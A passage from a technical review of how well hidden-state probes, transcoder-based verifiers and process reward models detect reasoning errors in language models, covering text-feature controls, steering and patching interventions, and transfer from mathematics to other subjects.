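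Good transfer does not rule out a shortcut either. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on GSM8K worked about as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench. The researchers took this as a sign that the GSM8K probe had not learned surface cues specific to one dataset. But a cue that works in both datasets, as length might, would also transfer.

### Three controls

The simplest control is a second classifier that predicts the same labels from text features alone, such as length or word frequencies. The difference between the probe's accuracy and this classifier's accuracy estimates how much of the probe's accuracy those features can't explain. If the text classifier is weak, this estimate will be too high.

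*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes reporting where a probe's score lies between a floor, the score that simple inputs already achieve, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input. Both can move when the data change. In one experiment, the share of variance that a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 with new data. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data held less information about the quantity being predicted. The probe still covered about 80% of the range between floor and ceiling.

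Researchers can also fit a regression that predicts the probe's scores from length, difficulty and similar variables, subtract the prediction, and compute AUROC from what remains. This removes some of the error signal if real errors make traces longer, and leaves in some of the variables' influence if their relationship to the scores isn't linear.

Controlling for a variable that coincides with the label cannot show what a probe detects. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in Qwen 3 14B. Its accuracy was 100%, but fell to chance after they removed the effects of dataset source, number of answer options and response length from the hidden states. Each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, so removing the effects of source also removed those of the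 label. A linear probe would then have fallen to chance whatever it had originally detected, so the drop does not support their conclusion that the probe detected only format.

A stricter control compares right and wrong traces for the same problem. The problem's difficulty and wording are then identical, so the difficulty detector in the example above would score 0.5. Length and format can still differ between the traces. The comparison also requires problems that the model solves only some of the time, and there may be few of these.

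### Three types of failure on hard mathematics

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on Qwen 3 4B and 8B, which wrote long chains of thought for 35,854 hard mathematics problems. Each model produced 144,000 traces, and 20% of the 4B model's traces and 17% of the 8B model's ended in a wrong answer.

The researchers sampled rollouts from about every second step of the wrong traces, usually eight per step. They counted a trace as recoverable at a given point if more than 10% of the rollouts from that point, or from any later point they checked, reached the right answer. A capability gap is a wrong trace that was unrecoverable before the first step. A near miss is a wrong trace that stayed recoverable throughout. A derailed trace (a "PIT" in the paper) was recoverable at first and became unrecoverable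 at a particular step.

That step isn't necessarily the first wrong step, because a trace still counts as recoverable if one of eight rollouts after a mistake reaches the right answer.

Their main probe is a small transformer that processes hidden states from layers 23 and 24, taken at one token per step. They trained it to predict whether the final answer was right, and its AUROC on new problems was 0.81 for both models. For comparison, they trained gradient-boosted trees on eleven features of the text, including how often the model checked or retracted earlier work, where the final answer appeared, and the number and length of sentences. The trees scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model.

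The probe's lead of about 0.035 was too large to be due to chance, but Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to require a lead of at least 0.05 as evidence that a probe uses information in the hidden states. The probe would have met that threshold against a weaker baseline, a logistic regression on the same eleven features, which scored only 0.75 and 0.74.

Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the trees' AUROC by about 0.04, almost exactly matching the probe alone. The probe therefore seems to capture nearly everything in the eleven features and a little more. The researchers also regressed five variables out of the probe's scores: trace length, difficulty, problem source, answer length, and whether the answer was a number. AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72, losing just over a quarter of the margin over chance.

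The table shows how often the probe missed each type of failure. A miss is a wrong trace that the probe gave at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Type of failure | Share of wrong traces, 4B | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Derailed trace | 39% | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The high miss rates partly reflect the threshold. At least 80% of all traces were right, so a well-calibrated probe rarely gives a trace less than a 50% chance of being right. But the order of the failure types does not depend on the threshold. The probe gave a randomly chosen derailed trace a higher chance of being right than a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time at 8B and 67% at 4B.

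Much of the difference in miss rates between derailed traces and near misses is associated with simpler variables. When Subhnil and colleagues controlled for trace length, the position of the answer, difficulty, and the chance of recovery at the start, the difference shrank from 35 percentage points to 12 at 8B, and from 22 to 4 at 4B.

The rest may reflect how settled the model is on its answer. Rollouts from the end of a near miss sometimes still reach the right answer, so the model has probably not settled on one. A derailed trace almost always leads to a wrong answer, perhaps the same one each time. A probe that measured how settled the model is would give the derailed trace the better score. It would also work on most traces, because the answers a model settles on are usually right. Subhnil and colleagues did not test this explanation.

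A second probe used the same hidden states, but for wrong traces its training target was the share of successful rollouts at each checked point instead of the final result. It ranked the failures in the opposite order, scoring a derailed trace above a near miss only 36% of the time for the 4B model and 40% for the 8B model.

This difference in targets could explain the reversal. The first probe's target is zero for every wrong trace, so training does not teach it how to order them, and their order depends on whatever else goes with right answers. The second probe's target at the last checked point is above 10% for every near miss and at most 10% for every derailed trace, so training pushes it to score near misses higher. The two probes also differ in their attention pattern, the weight they give to each step and the length of training, so the researchers do not attribute the reversal to the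 targets alone. Either way, the hidden states alone do not determine how a probe ranks failures.

### Finding the step that derailed a trace

Traces tend to derail late, with a median position 70% of the way through at 4B and 75% at 8B. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a rule that uses only the trace's length and always picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through. With a fraction of 0.75, it would pick step 15 of a 21-step trace. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the labelled step.

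At 4B, a probe trained specifically to find the step where the reasoning derails was correct on 46.3% of derailed traces, compared with 46.9% for the length rule, and it did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. At 8B, the only probe tested was correct on 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

The 4B probes had learned something other than the rule. On about a third of the traces, only the probe or only the rule was correct, each about equally often. The average of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one of two training set-ups and had no clear lead in the other.

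Two flaws may have lowered the probes' scores. The labels are noisy because they come from 4 to 16 rollouts per point, and nobody knows how high a perfect predictor would score against them. The researchers also extracted hidden states from earlier tokens than they intended, so for about half of the traces, the state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier step.

The result shows how accurate a rule based on position can be, so it matters more that ReProbe lacks a comparison with such a rule. The result does not contradict the success of ReProbe, whose labels mark wrong steps whether or not they derail the trace.

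Subhnil and colleagues obtained a larger lead over text with transcoder features, which circuit-based verifiers also use. Given one wrong trace per problem, their classifier distinguished capability gaps from derailed traces with an AUROC of 0.72 on the 8B model. The strongest baseline without hidden states scored 0.67, and the same classifier scored 0.65 on ordinary hidden states. On the 4B model, the lead over the baseline was 0.049, just short of the required 0.05. The transcoder input was 40 to 64 times as wide as the hidden states, which may account for part of its advantage over them.

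### A larger gap in a smaller study

Yuan and colleagues report a much wider gap between a probe and a text-based classifier. Using only the first step of solutions by Qwen 2.5 3B, a classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.59, while a probe reached 0.79. They conclude that the model internally detects errors that are not apparent in its writing.

The comparison gives the probe an advantage. The text classifier used only the words of the step, but the hidden state at that step also carries information about the problem, so the probe could have learned to recognise hard problems. A word-frequency classifier also needs more than a few hundred examples to learn which words matter. The sample is small, and the paper gives its size as 89 in one table and 200 in another. In the table with 89, the probe's 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 0.84, so its true lead over the text classifier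 could be under 0.05.

Yuan and colleagues also compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. They sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems, but only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions. In the four models in their main comparison, wrong solutions had error scores 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher than right ones. If the scores are roughly normal, this corresponds to AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.69. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the AUROC would be about 0.65, far below the 0.95 that its probe reached across different problems. Much of the probe's accuracy may therefore come from differences between problems. In a fifth model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, right solutions had higher error scores than wrong ones, but this could easily be chance because the comparison included only 14 problems.

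### Two answers to the same question

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) separates prediction across questions from prediction within one question. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Given a few facts and rules, the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin's probe used the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, taken only from traces that had not yet stated an answer.

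Across questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. But prompt length and the number of rules needed for the proof reached 0.686 alone. Kirin therefore repeated the test on 1,164 harder questions and added six features of the question to the baseline. The baseline then scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain just includes zero. One of the six features was the correct option, which would be unknown in practice, so this baseline is stronger than one a real monitor could use.

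Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. Kirin formed 73 such pairs, and the probe gave the right answer the better score in 74% of them (95% interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. This is good evidence that the probe detected more than difficulty, but not that it detected something absent from the text, because a word-frequency classifier using the same 48 tokens was correct on 75% of the pairs.

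Both classifiers may have detected how soon the answer came. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually came sooner. The probe was correct on 76% of the pairs in which the wrong answer came sooner, but on only 52% of the others. The early tokens may show that the model is about to answer hastily, which is useful but different from detecting a faulty step. On GSM8K, the probe was correct on 53% of 253 pairs, which is consistent with chance.

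Kirin also found that a limit on output length can create false errors. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the model's GSM8K answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers the program could read were correct. Many of the original labels had recorded whether the model ran out of tokens. The 512-token limit that Yuan and colleagues set may have had the same effect on MATH. Comparing traces of the same problem would not remove this effect, because one trace can reach the limit while another does not.

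### How much could be a shortcut?

In the experiment by Subhnil and colleagues, a classifier using only eleven text features achieved nearly nine tenths of the probe's margin over chance. Some or all of that share could come from shortcuts. The link between trace length and failure, for example, may well differ between algebra and law, but a model that keeps retracting its work could be making errors in either. The probe's remaining lead is small, and a better text classifier might reduce it further.

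The probe's lead over text features may also depend on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares the two on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. The probe's lead was 4.4 percentage points in Qwen 3 1.7B and 5.8 in Qwen 3 4B, but 24.9 in Llama 3.2 3B. Subhnil and colleagues studied only Qwen 3, so the small lead they found may not be typical of other models.

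Probes clearly beat text features in some settings where researchers restrict the surface cues. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen 3 0.6B whether conclusions followed from their premises. Half of the conclusions contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered yes to all 1,200, yet a probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.76 for a measure of word overlap. A probe still scored 0.82 when the researchers removed the premises, so part of the signal came from the conclusion alone. But where an invalid conclusion used the same words in swapped roles, removing the premises lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.59, so on those items the probe must have depended on whether the conclusion followed.

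When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, text features outperformed the probe. For Qwen 3 4B, ten features of the visible answer scored 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the probe, mainly because the model's failures were often fragments or half-finished conclusions. Four measures of difficulty also outperformed every probe that used hidden states from before the answer.

These last comparisons come closest to testing the controls under transfer, because the researchers evaluated on logical structures absent from training, though the subject and task stayed the same. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* applies probes trained on one factual dataset to another without retraining, but the answers it studies are short and contain no chain of thought.

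No study appears to have applied the text-only, length and within-problem controls when transferring a reasoning-error probe between subjects. Yuan and colleagues reported weak transfer from MATH to ARC without these controls, and Subhnil and colleagues used only mathematics. To test the shortcut explanation, researchers could train a probe and a strong text classifier on mathematics, apply both to science questions, and compare right and wrong traces of the same problem in each subject. If the probe scored near 0.5 within mathematics problems, its overall accuracy in mathematics must have come from differences between problems, and its failure on science would be little evidence about errors. If it did well within mathematics problems but not within science problems, and a probe trained on science did well within science problems, the failure would more likely be due to a difference in error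 signatures.

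## Interventions: does changing the error signal change the answer?

A signal inside a model can predict errors without helping to cause them. To test whether it does help cause them, researchers change the signal and check whether the answer changes.

The result matters for transfer because a detector may respond to the cause of an error or only to a by-product. If a model goes wrong because it multiplies too early, a detector that responds to the premature multiplication should work wherever the model makes that mistake, in a bare expression or in a word problem, while one that responds to a by-product, such as a longer trace, works only where the by-product still accompanies errors. But a causal signal doesn't guarantee transfer between domains, since detecting premature multiplication doesn't help detect a misread statute. A by-product such as general uncertainty might even accompany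 errors in more domains than any one cause does.

### Two corrected calculations

Zhao and colleagues used CRV to correct two arithmetic errors. In the first, the model multiplied too early in (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)) and got 105. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers traced the warning to an unusually active last-layer feature that they associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to the faulty step and held this feature at zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct.

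The second expression was (−(5 + (4 × 9))), which equals −41. The model correctly computed 41 but then subtracted it from −1 and got −42. This time the researchers suspected that the multiplication signal was too weak, because the leading minus sign amounts to multiplying by −1. They amplified a multiplication feature just before the faulty step, and the model wrote −1 × 41 = −41.

These cases show that changing one feature can change which operation the model performs next, but they are weaker evidence that the feature caused the error. A last-layer feature acts almost directly on the next word, so holding it at zero may just have made "Multiply" less likely. The first expression had only one addition and one multiplication left, so a model that didn't multiply would probably add, which was correct. Any edit that blocked "Multiply" might have worked, even if the mistake began much earlier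 in the network.

The edits also changed something narrower than the signature CRV detects. CRV's classifier uses only summary statistics, which don't include what any feature means, but the researchers chose which features to edit by interpreting them. Multiplication was too strong in one case and too weak in the other, so no fixed adjustment would have corrected both.

Zhao and colleagues present the interventions as a proof of concept. They don't report a success rate over a larger set of errors or a comparison with random features, although their arithmetic data contain many wrong steps they could have tested. The method might correct half of these or very few, and it might also make correct steps wrong.

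In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller test on a different behaviour, reasoning models' habit of writing "wait" and reconsidering. They took a sparse approximation of what reasoning training had changed in a 7-billion-parameter model, used fixed criteria to select 5,623 features linked to hesitation, and removed them all. The frequency of "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens. Altering even 50,000 random features had less effect. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, so the edit had not simply damaged the model. CRV's interventions would need similar controls to support a general claim about errors.

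### Four attempts to use a probe's signal

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their error probe to improve a model's answers, and concluded that the probe's signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The table shows accuracy before and after the main variants. For the choice among 12 traces, "before" is the accuracy of choosing one at random.

| Attempt | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
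| Steering, strength 1 | 53% → 55% | 60% → 61% |
| Steering, strength 8 | 53% → 47% | 60% → 64% |
| Probe chooses among 12 traces | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
| Model revises every answer | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Patching: replace hidden states | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
| Patching: blend states half and half | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |
| Patching test: subtract error direction | 65% → 65% | 33% → 47% |

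Steering changes the hidden state along the probe's direction while the model writes. A strength of 1 removes the component along that direction, and a strength of 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large. The largest gain in accuracy at any strength was 4 percentage points. If the researchers used 200 problems, as in their main test of the probe, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

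Two of the four attempts do not test causation because they do not change the model's computation. When the probe chose among 12 traces, it did worse than majority voting (picking the most common answer), which scored 75% with both models. About 90% of problems had at least one correct trace among the 12, so the probe was poor at ranking traces of the same problem. It had already found only small differences between right and wrong solutions to the same problem, which hinted at this weakness.

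Asking a model to revise its work helps only if the model can repair its mistakes. Even when the researchers requested revisions only for answers they knew to be wrong, accuracy rose by just 1 point, and a perfect error detector would have done no better in this set-up.

In their patching experiment, Yuan and colleagues took hidden states from a correct solution and inserted them into a new attempt at the same problem. Two solutions rarely have the same words in the same places, so the inserted states probably did not fit the text around them. Blending the states half and half did more damage than replacing them outright, which suggests that the later layers could make little use of the mixture. An accuracy of zero shows that the edit broke the model, so we can't use this result to determine what the error signal does.

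The last row of the table fits the researchers' conclusion least well. Subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy by 14 points, yet the researchers count this as a failure. The 7B model's patching results are all consistent with a test of 15 problems, in which case the gain would be two more correct answers. A test that small can't show whether the signal is causal.

### What a failed edit can show

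One problem with steering along a probe's weights is that the weights are designed for detection. A probe may give weight to one dimension only to cancel noise in another, so its weights need not follow the difference between the two groups it separates. Mehrafarin and Konstas measured the median cosine between their probes' weights and the pattern that separated the groups. It was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of about 73° and 77°. The pattern was almost identical to the difference between the group means, so steering along the weights mostly pushes the model in directions unrelated to that difference.

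Steering along a single direction may also be too narrow a test, since a null result for one direction need not hold for several. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted a false step into solutions that Gemma 2 9B had originally got right, then let the model continue. Probes could predict whether the model would follow the false step, but steering along one probe direction had no more effect than steering along random ones in 11,556 generations. Steering along eight directions at once stopped the model from following the false step in 14 of 57 cases. This effect appeared mainly at high strengths, so some of it may be general disruption.

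Their experiment also shows that the same kind of mistake can affect the final answer much more often in one task than in another. After the researchers altered a number in a GSM8K solution, the model gave a wrong final answer only 3.9% of the time, compared with 64.5% in longer arithmetic problems. If a probe were trained to predict whether the final answer is correct, solutions with an altered number would therefore usually be labeled correct in GSM8K and incorrect in the longer problems. This could reduce transfer even if the model represented the mistake the same way in both tasks.

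Removing a signal can show that a model uses it, even when steering along it doesn't correct errors. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, a 2026 study of medical errors, fixed steering failed to correct a model's mistakes, but erasing the same signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, so the model was using something in that direction. The best evidence for Yuan and colleagues' conclusion is therefore steering at strength 1, which removed the probe's direction without lowering accuracy. However, the model may hold the same information in other directions that the edit left intact.

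*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) changed the error signal indirectly, by removing a corrupted value the model had to work with. An error probe then fired 32–39% of the time, down from 96–100%, but accuracy did not rise by a similar amount. This is good evidence that lowering an error signal does not necessarily repair the answer. It is weaker evidence that the signal had no causal role, because removing a wrong value does not give the model the right one.

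A null result is also hard to interpret without a positive control, which shows that the same kind of edit works on something else. Yuan and colleagues report no such control. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), a study of empathy in language models, requires one before accepting a null result.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough search for a direction that improves reasoning. They trained a 3-million-parameter model to combine six numbers into a target number, writing out its search and backtracking from dead ends. By the end of a trace, probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be right. The researchers then steered the model with probe weights, differences between group means, and vectors trained to make the right final answer more likely.

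None of the three interventions consistently helped. In one set of tests on 256 problems, the trained vectors at best corrected 5 answers and spoiled 3, while steering all 22 attention heads with probe weights corrected 3 and spoiled 7. The trained vectors avoid the objection that probe weights are the wrong direction for an edit. But each vector was the same for every problem, and the right move depends on the numbers in the problem. A fixed vector might make the model search more carefully, but it can't specify a particular move, such as multiplying 10 by 50.

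### Directions built for single questions

Mehrafarin and Konstas tested a different direction for each question. To compute it, they separately averaged the "recovering" and "failed" hidden states they had used to train their probes, then subtracted half of the failed average from the recovering average. Just before the model answered, they rotated the last hidden state of the prompt to point in this direction, keeping its length unchanged.

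| Hidden state rotated towards | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation, direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| No rotation, chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| The question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| The question's failed average | 9% | 16% |
| The average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

When each question had its own direction, Llama was more accurate than with a full chain of thought and wrote about a tenth as many tokens. However, building these directions requires labels that depend on the correct answers, so the model could not reach this 85% accuracy on new questions. When the researchers trained a regression to predict the direction from the prompt alone, Llama was only as accurate as when it answered directly.

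On some tasks, the direction may simply contain the answer. With the question's own direction, Llama evaluated every Boolean expression correctly, usually in about three tokens. With the failed average, it got only 7% right. Guessing between true and false would give about 50%, so the failed average must have led the model to the wrong answer or to none at all. On multi-step arithmetic, the direction seems to have started a useful computation, since the model wrote out short calculations and got 82% right, compared with 66% for its chain of thought.

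*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026), an earlier patching study by the same group, shows how much of such an effect can come from disturbance alone. The researchers inserted single states from a chain of thought into a prompt for a direct answer. For over 99% of GSM8K questions, at least one inserted state led to the correct answer, but a typical solution offers more than 2,000 combinations of token and layer to try, so one success is easy to get. When the researchers replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the insertions still worked, so most but not all of the effect depended on what the states contained.

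The task averages use the same answers and were tested on the questions they came from, yet they gave no overall gain, and their effects varied widely between tasks. In Llama, the task direction raised accuracy from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on multi-step arithmetic, but lowered it from 71% to 42% on a task about humorous misspellings. Perhaps the part that arithmetic questions share makes the model write out steps, which helps only on questions that need calculation. In Qwen, applying one task's direction to another task lowered accuracy in 465 of 600 pairs.

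What a model needs to answer correctly is therefore largely specific to the individual question rather than the domain. In Llama, the recovering and failed averages for the same question were about 27° apart, while the recovering averages for two questions from the same task were about 34° apart. Averaging over a task removes much of the difference between questions, and with it most of the benefit.

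Detecting errors requires less specificity than correcting them. Probes trained on the same labels partly transferred to other tasks. A detector needs only a pattern that failures share, while a correction has to supply what a particular question lacks. A verifier might therefore transfer well even if no shared edit can repair the errors it finds.

### Why the results differ

The three main studies edited different things. Zhao and colleagues changed one feature at a known faulty step, and Mehrafarin and Konstas changed the direction of one hidden state before the answer began. Both fitted their edits to the individual problem, using knowledge of the mistake or of the correct answer. Yuan and colleagues steered the model in the same direction on every problem, or inserted states from a different solution. Their edits failed, but this does not contradict the other two studies' successes. Mehrafarin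 and Konstas' edits failed in much the same way when they used task averages.

Timing matters as much as the choice of direction. Rotating Llama's state once towards a question's recovering average gave 80% accuracy, but repeating the rotation at every token the model wrote reduced accuracy to 6%. Mehrafarin and Konstas might have concluded that the direction was not useful if they had tried only the second version.

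The successful edits don't show that error signals are causal either, because an edit that supplies part of an answer can correct a model without changing the signal a verifier uses. Yuan and colleagues showed only that their probe's direction was not a practical way to correct errors. Their conclusion goes further than this result supports, since the direction may still be part of the computation that produces those errors.

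None of these studies tested whether detectors based on causal features transfer better than detectors based on by-products. CRV would be a natural place to start, because its features can be switched off one at a time. Researchers could train two detectors on arithmetic, one using features that change the model's next step when switched off, and the other using features that predict errors equally well but don't affect the next step. If the first detector kept more of its accuracy on word problems, that would be direct evidence that causal features transfer better.

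## Process reward models tested outside their training domain

Process reward models (PRMs) trained on mathematics add little in subjects that involve no calculation. Better transfer was plausible because a PRM starts out as a language model that has already learned something about law, biology and history. Training on mathematics might have taught it a general skill of checking steps that it could apply to those subjects.

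### From step scores to a chosen answer

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train the PRM in *VersaPRM* by putting a separator after each step and teaching the model to predict a plus sign there if the step is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. The training loss counts only these predictions, so the model learns to judge steps rather than write them. At test time, the probability of a plus sign is the step's score. Kamoi and colleagues do the same with the words "correct" and "incorrect".

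Besides the product or minimum of its step scores, a trace's overall score can be the last one or their average. In weighted majority voting, each trace votes for its own final answer, and its vote counts in proportion to its score. Suppose a model writes five traces for one question, each with three steps:

| Trace | Answer | Step scores | Minimum | Last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
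| 2 | A | 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | A | 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | B | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 5 | B | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Ordinary majority voting picks A by three votes to two. With the minimum, the votes for A add up to 0.6 and those for B to 1.2, so B wins. A wins with the last score (2.2 to 1.4) and with the average (1.8 to 1.4). Best-of-N with the average would pick B because trace 4 has the highest average. Zeng and colleagues found that the minimum worked best overall.

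Weighted voting can hide a PRM's failure in a new subject because uninformative scores barely change the outcome of a majority vote. Identical scores leave it unchanged, and random scores have little effect when there are many traces. In best-of-N, random scores amount to picking a trace at random, so the same failure usually lowers accuracy below that of a majority vote.

### Mathematics PRMs on other subjects

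In an early test on recent exams that included physics and chemistry, the mathematics PRM that Lightman and colleagues built in 2023 still picked the correct answer more often than majority voting did. But such questions consist largely of calculation, so the kind of reasoning changed less than the subject did.

Zeng and colleagues tested PRMs on a wider range of subjects, using about 150 questions from each of the 14 in MMLU-Pro. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated the traces. Each PRM scored the steps of 16 traces per question, and each trace's vote was weighted by its lowest step score. The table gives the accuracy of an unweighted majority vote and the percentage points that each PRM added. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM started from a language model specialised in mathematics and LlamaPRM800K from a general-purpose one, but both were trained on human labels from Lightman and colleagues. VersaPRM is LlamaPRM800K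 after further training on all 14 subjects.

| Subject | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +4.80 | +3.00 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +2.94 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +2.00 | +1.80 | +7.46 |
| Biology | 75.38 | +0.31 | +1.00 | +4.62 |
| Law | 35.93 | +0.35 | +0.97 | +7.93 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | +0.34 | +0.47 | +4.30 |
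| History | 49.20 | +0.20 | +0.67 | +1.47 |
| All except mathematics | 56.61 | +0.71 | +1.10 | +3.68 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM corrected about seven of the 150 mathematics questions, but on average less than one question in history, law, philosophy or biology. The paper's abstract lists a 1.3-point gain in law for this model, but in the detailed results that figure belongs to a different PRM, Math-Shepherd. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's gains in physics and chemistry are consistent with the result of Lightman and colleagues. In best-of-N, none of the publicly available mathematics PRMs beat majority voting outside mathematics, so they were poor at ranking traces there. Their small gains in weighted voting came mostly from the vote itself.

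### Training on fourteen subjects

To train VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues needed step labels in subjects where almost none existed. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate 16 traces for each of 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions, all separate from the test questions. They then used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to identify the first bad step, if any, in each trace, with the correct answer included in the prompt. The instructions counted a step as bad if it was wrong, irrelevant or hard to verify. After filtering, 84,098 traces remained, and 56% contained a bad step.

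The researchers checked 90 traces by hand. They agreed with the model on 83% of the traces it had called correct and 70% of those in which it had found an error, and estimated that about 75% of all traces had correct labels. With a sample this small, the true figure could be from about 67% to 84%. Access to the correct answer was essential. When they removed it, along with the definitions of good and bad steps, agreement on the "correct" traces fell from 83% to 7%. This labelling method would therefore be of little use on questions whose answers nobody knows, where supervision matters most.

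The further training more than tripled the PRM's gain outside mathematics, from 1.10 to 3.68 points. In law the gain rose to 7.93 points, or 11 to 12 of 145 questions. But the gain in mathematics also rose, by 3.47 points, so the new subjects do not explain all of the improvement. The PRM had also learned to handle multiple-choice questions and traces from the same small Llama model that wrote the test traces.

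To separate these effects, Zeng and colleagues trained one version on only the mathematics part of the new data and another on an equally large random sample from all the subjects. Both training sets had the same format and traces from the same author, but the version trained on all subjects did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it. Training on varied subjects therefore helped beyond any benefit from adapting to the format.

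However, every subject tested was also in the training data, and Zeng and colleagues report no test with a subject left out of training. The result therefore shows that covering a subject in training helps, but doesn't show that a PRM can evaluate reasoning in subjects missing from its training data.

A version of VersaPRM built on a mathematics-specialised Qwen model did worse than the Llama version, which the researchers attribute to Qwen's weaker general knowledge. VersaPRM also worked on traces by stronger models. On law questions answered by DeepSeek-R1, it improved slightly on a majority vote among 16 traces and did better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.

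### Finding the error with labels from the same subjects

Choosing a good answer is easier than finding a wrong step. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the traces and labels of Zeng and colleagues to measure how well a PRM finds the first error when it has training labels from every subject it is tested on. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on 67,337 traces and tested it on 8,360 others. The model found the first wrong step in 77.09% of the faulty traces but recognized only 36.40% of the correct traces as error-free, for a first-error F1 of 49.45.

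The training, development and test sets add up to exactly the 84,098 traces of Zeng and colleagues, so Jia and colleagues probably split the data by trace. With about 15 traces per question, nearly every test question would then also have appeared in training, which should have made the test easy.

Noisy labels explain only part of the low score. If the hand check by Zeng and colleagues is representative, a perfect verifier would agree with about 83% of the "correct" labels and 70% of the "wrong" ones, for an F1 of about 76. The PRM's main problem was false alarms, which accumulate over a trace. If it wrongly flagged 15% of correct steps, it would reject about 62% of correct six-step solutions. A higher threshold for flagging steps might raise F1 by passing more correct solutions, but it would also miss some errors.

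Jia and colleagues also trained a PRM on labels that showed only whether each trace contained an error, not where the error was. It reached an F1 of 46.01, so labeling the error's location added just 3.44 points on these data. When labels are this noisy, marking individual steps may not be worth much extra effort.

### Finding errors in science and logic

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test with human labels. It contains 3,595 solutions by 15 language models to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators marked the first error in each solution, discussed disagreements, and dropped about 15% of solutions. The table gives first-error F1 on this benchmark and on ProcessBench's mathematics problems. The last three rows show ordinary language models prompted to find the first error.

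| Verifier | Mathematics | Sciences | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 27.5 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 42.3 | 33.4 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 31.1 | 26.7 |
| VersaPRM | 51.5 | 30.3 | 37.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B, prompted | 59.3 | 32.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 72.7 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, prompted | 83.4 | 63.5 | 64.0 |

The mathematics PRMs lost 40 points or more outside mathematics, but the prompted models also lost 19 to 25. Some of the drop therefore comes from the benchmark. Its solutions average 13.7 steps, compared with 7.1 in ProcessBench, and F1 tends to fall as solutions get longer.

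Thresholds may account for another part. Sun and colleagues chose a threshold for each subject for VersaPRM and Universal-PRM-7B, using 40 labelled solutions. For the two Qwen PRMs, they used the models' built-in right-or-wrong decisions, which Zhang and colleagues had trained on mathematics, so a shift in scores on other subjects could have lowered their F1. In the comparison with ReProbe, which used a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, a PRM from the same group lost much less accuracy outside mathematics.

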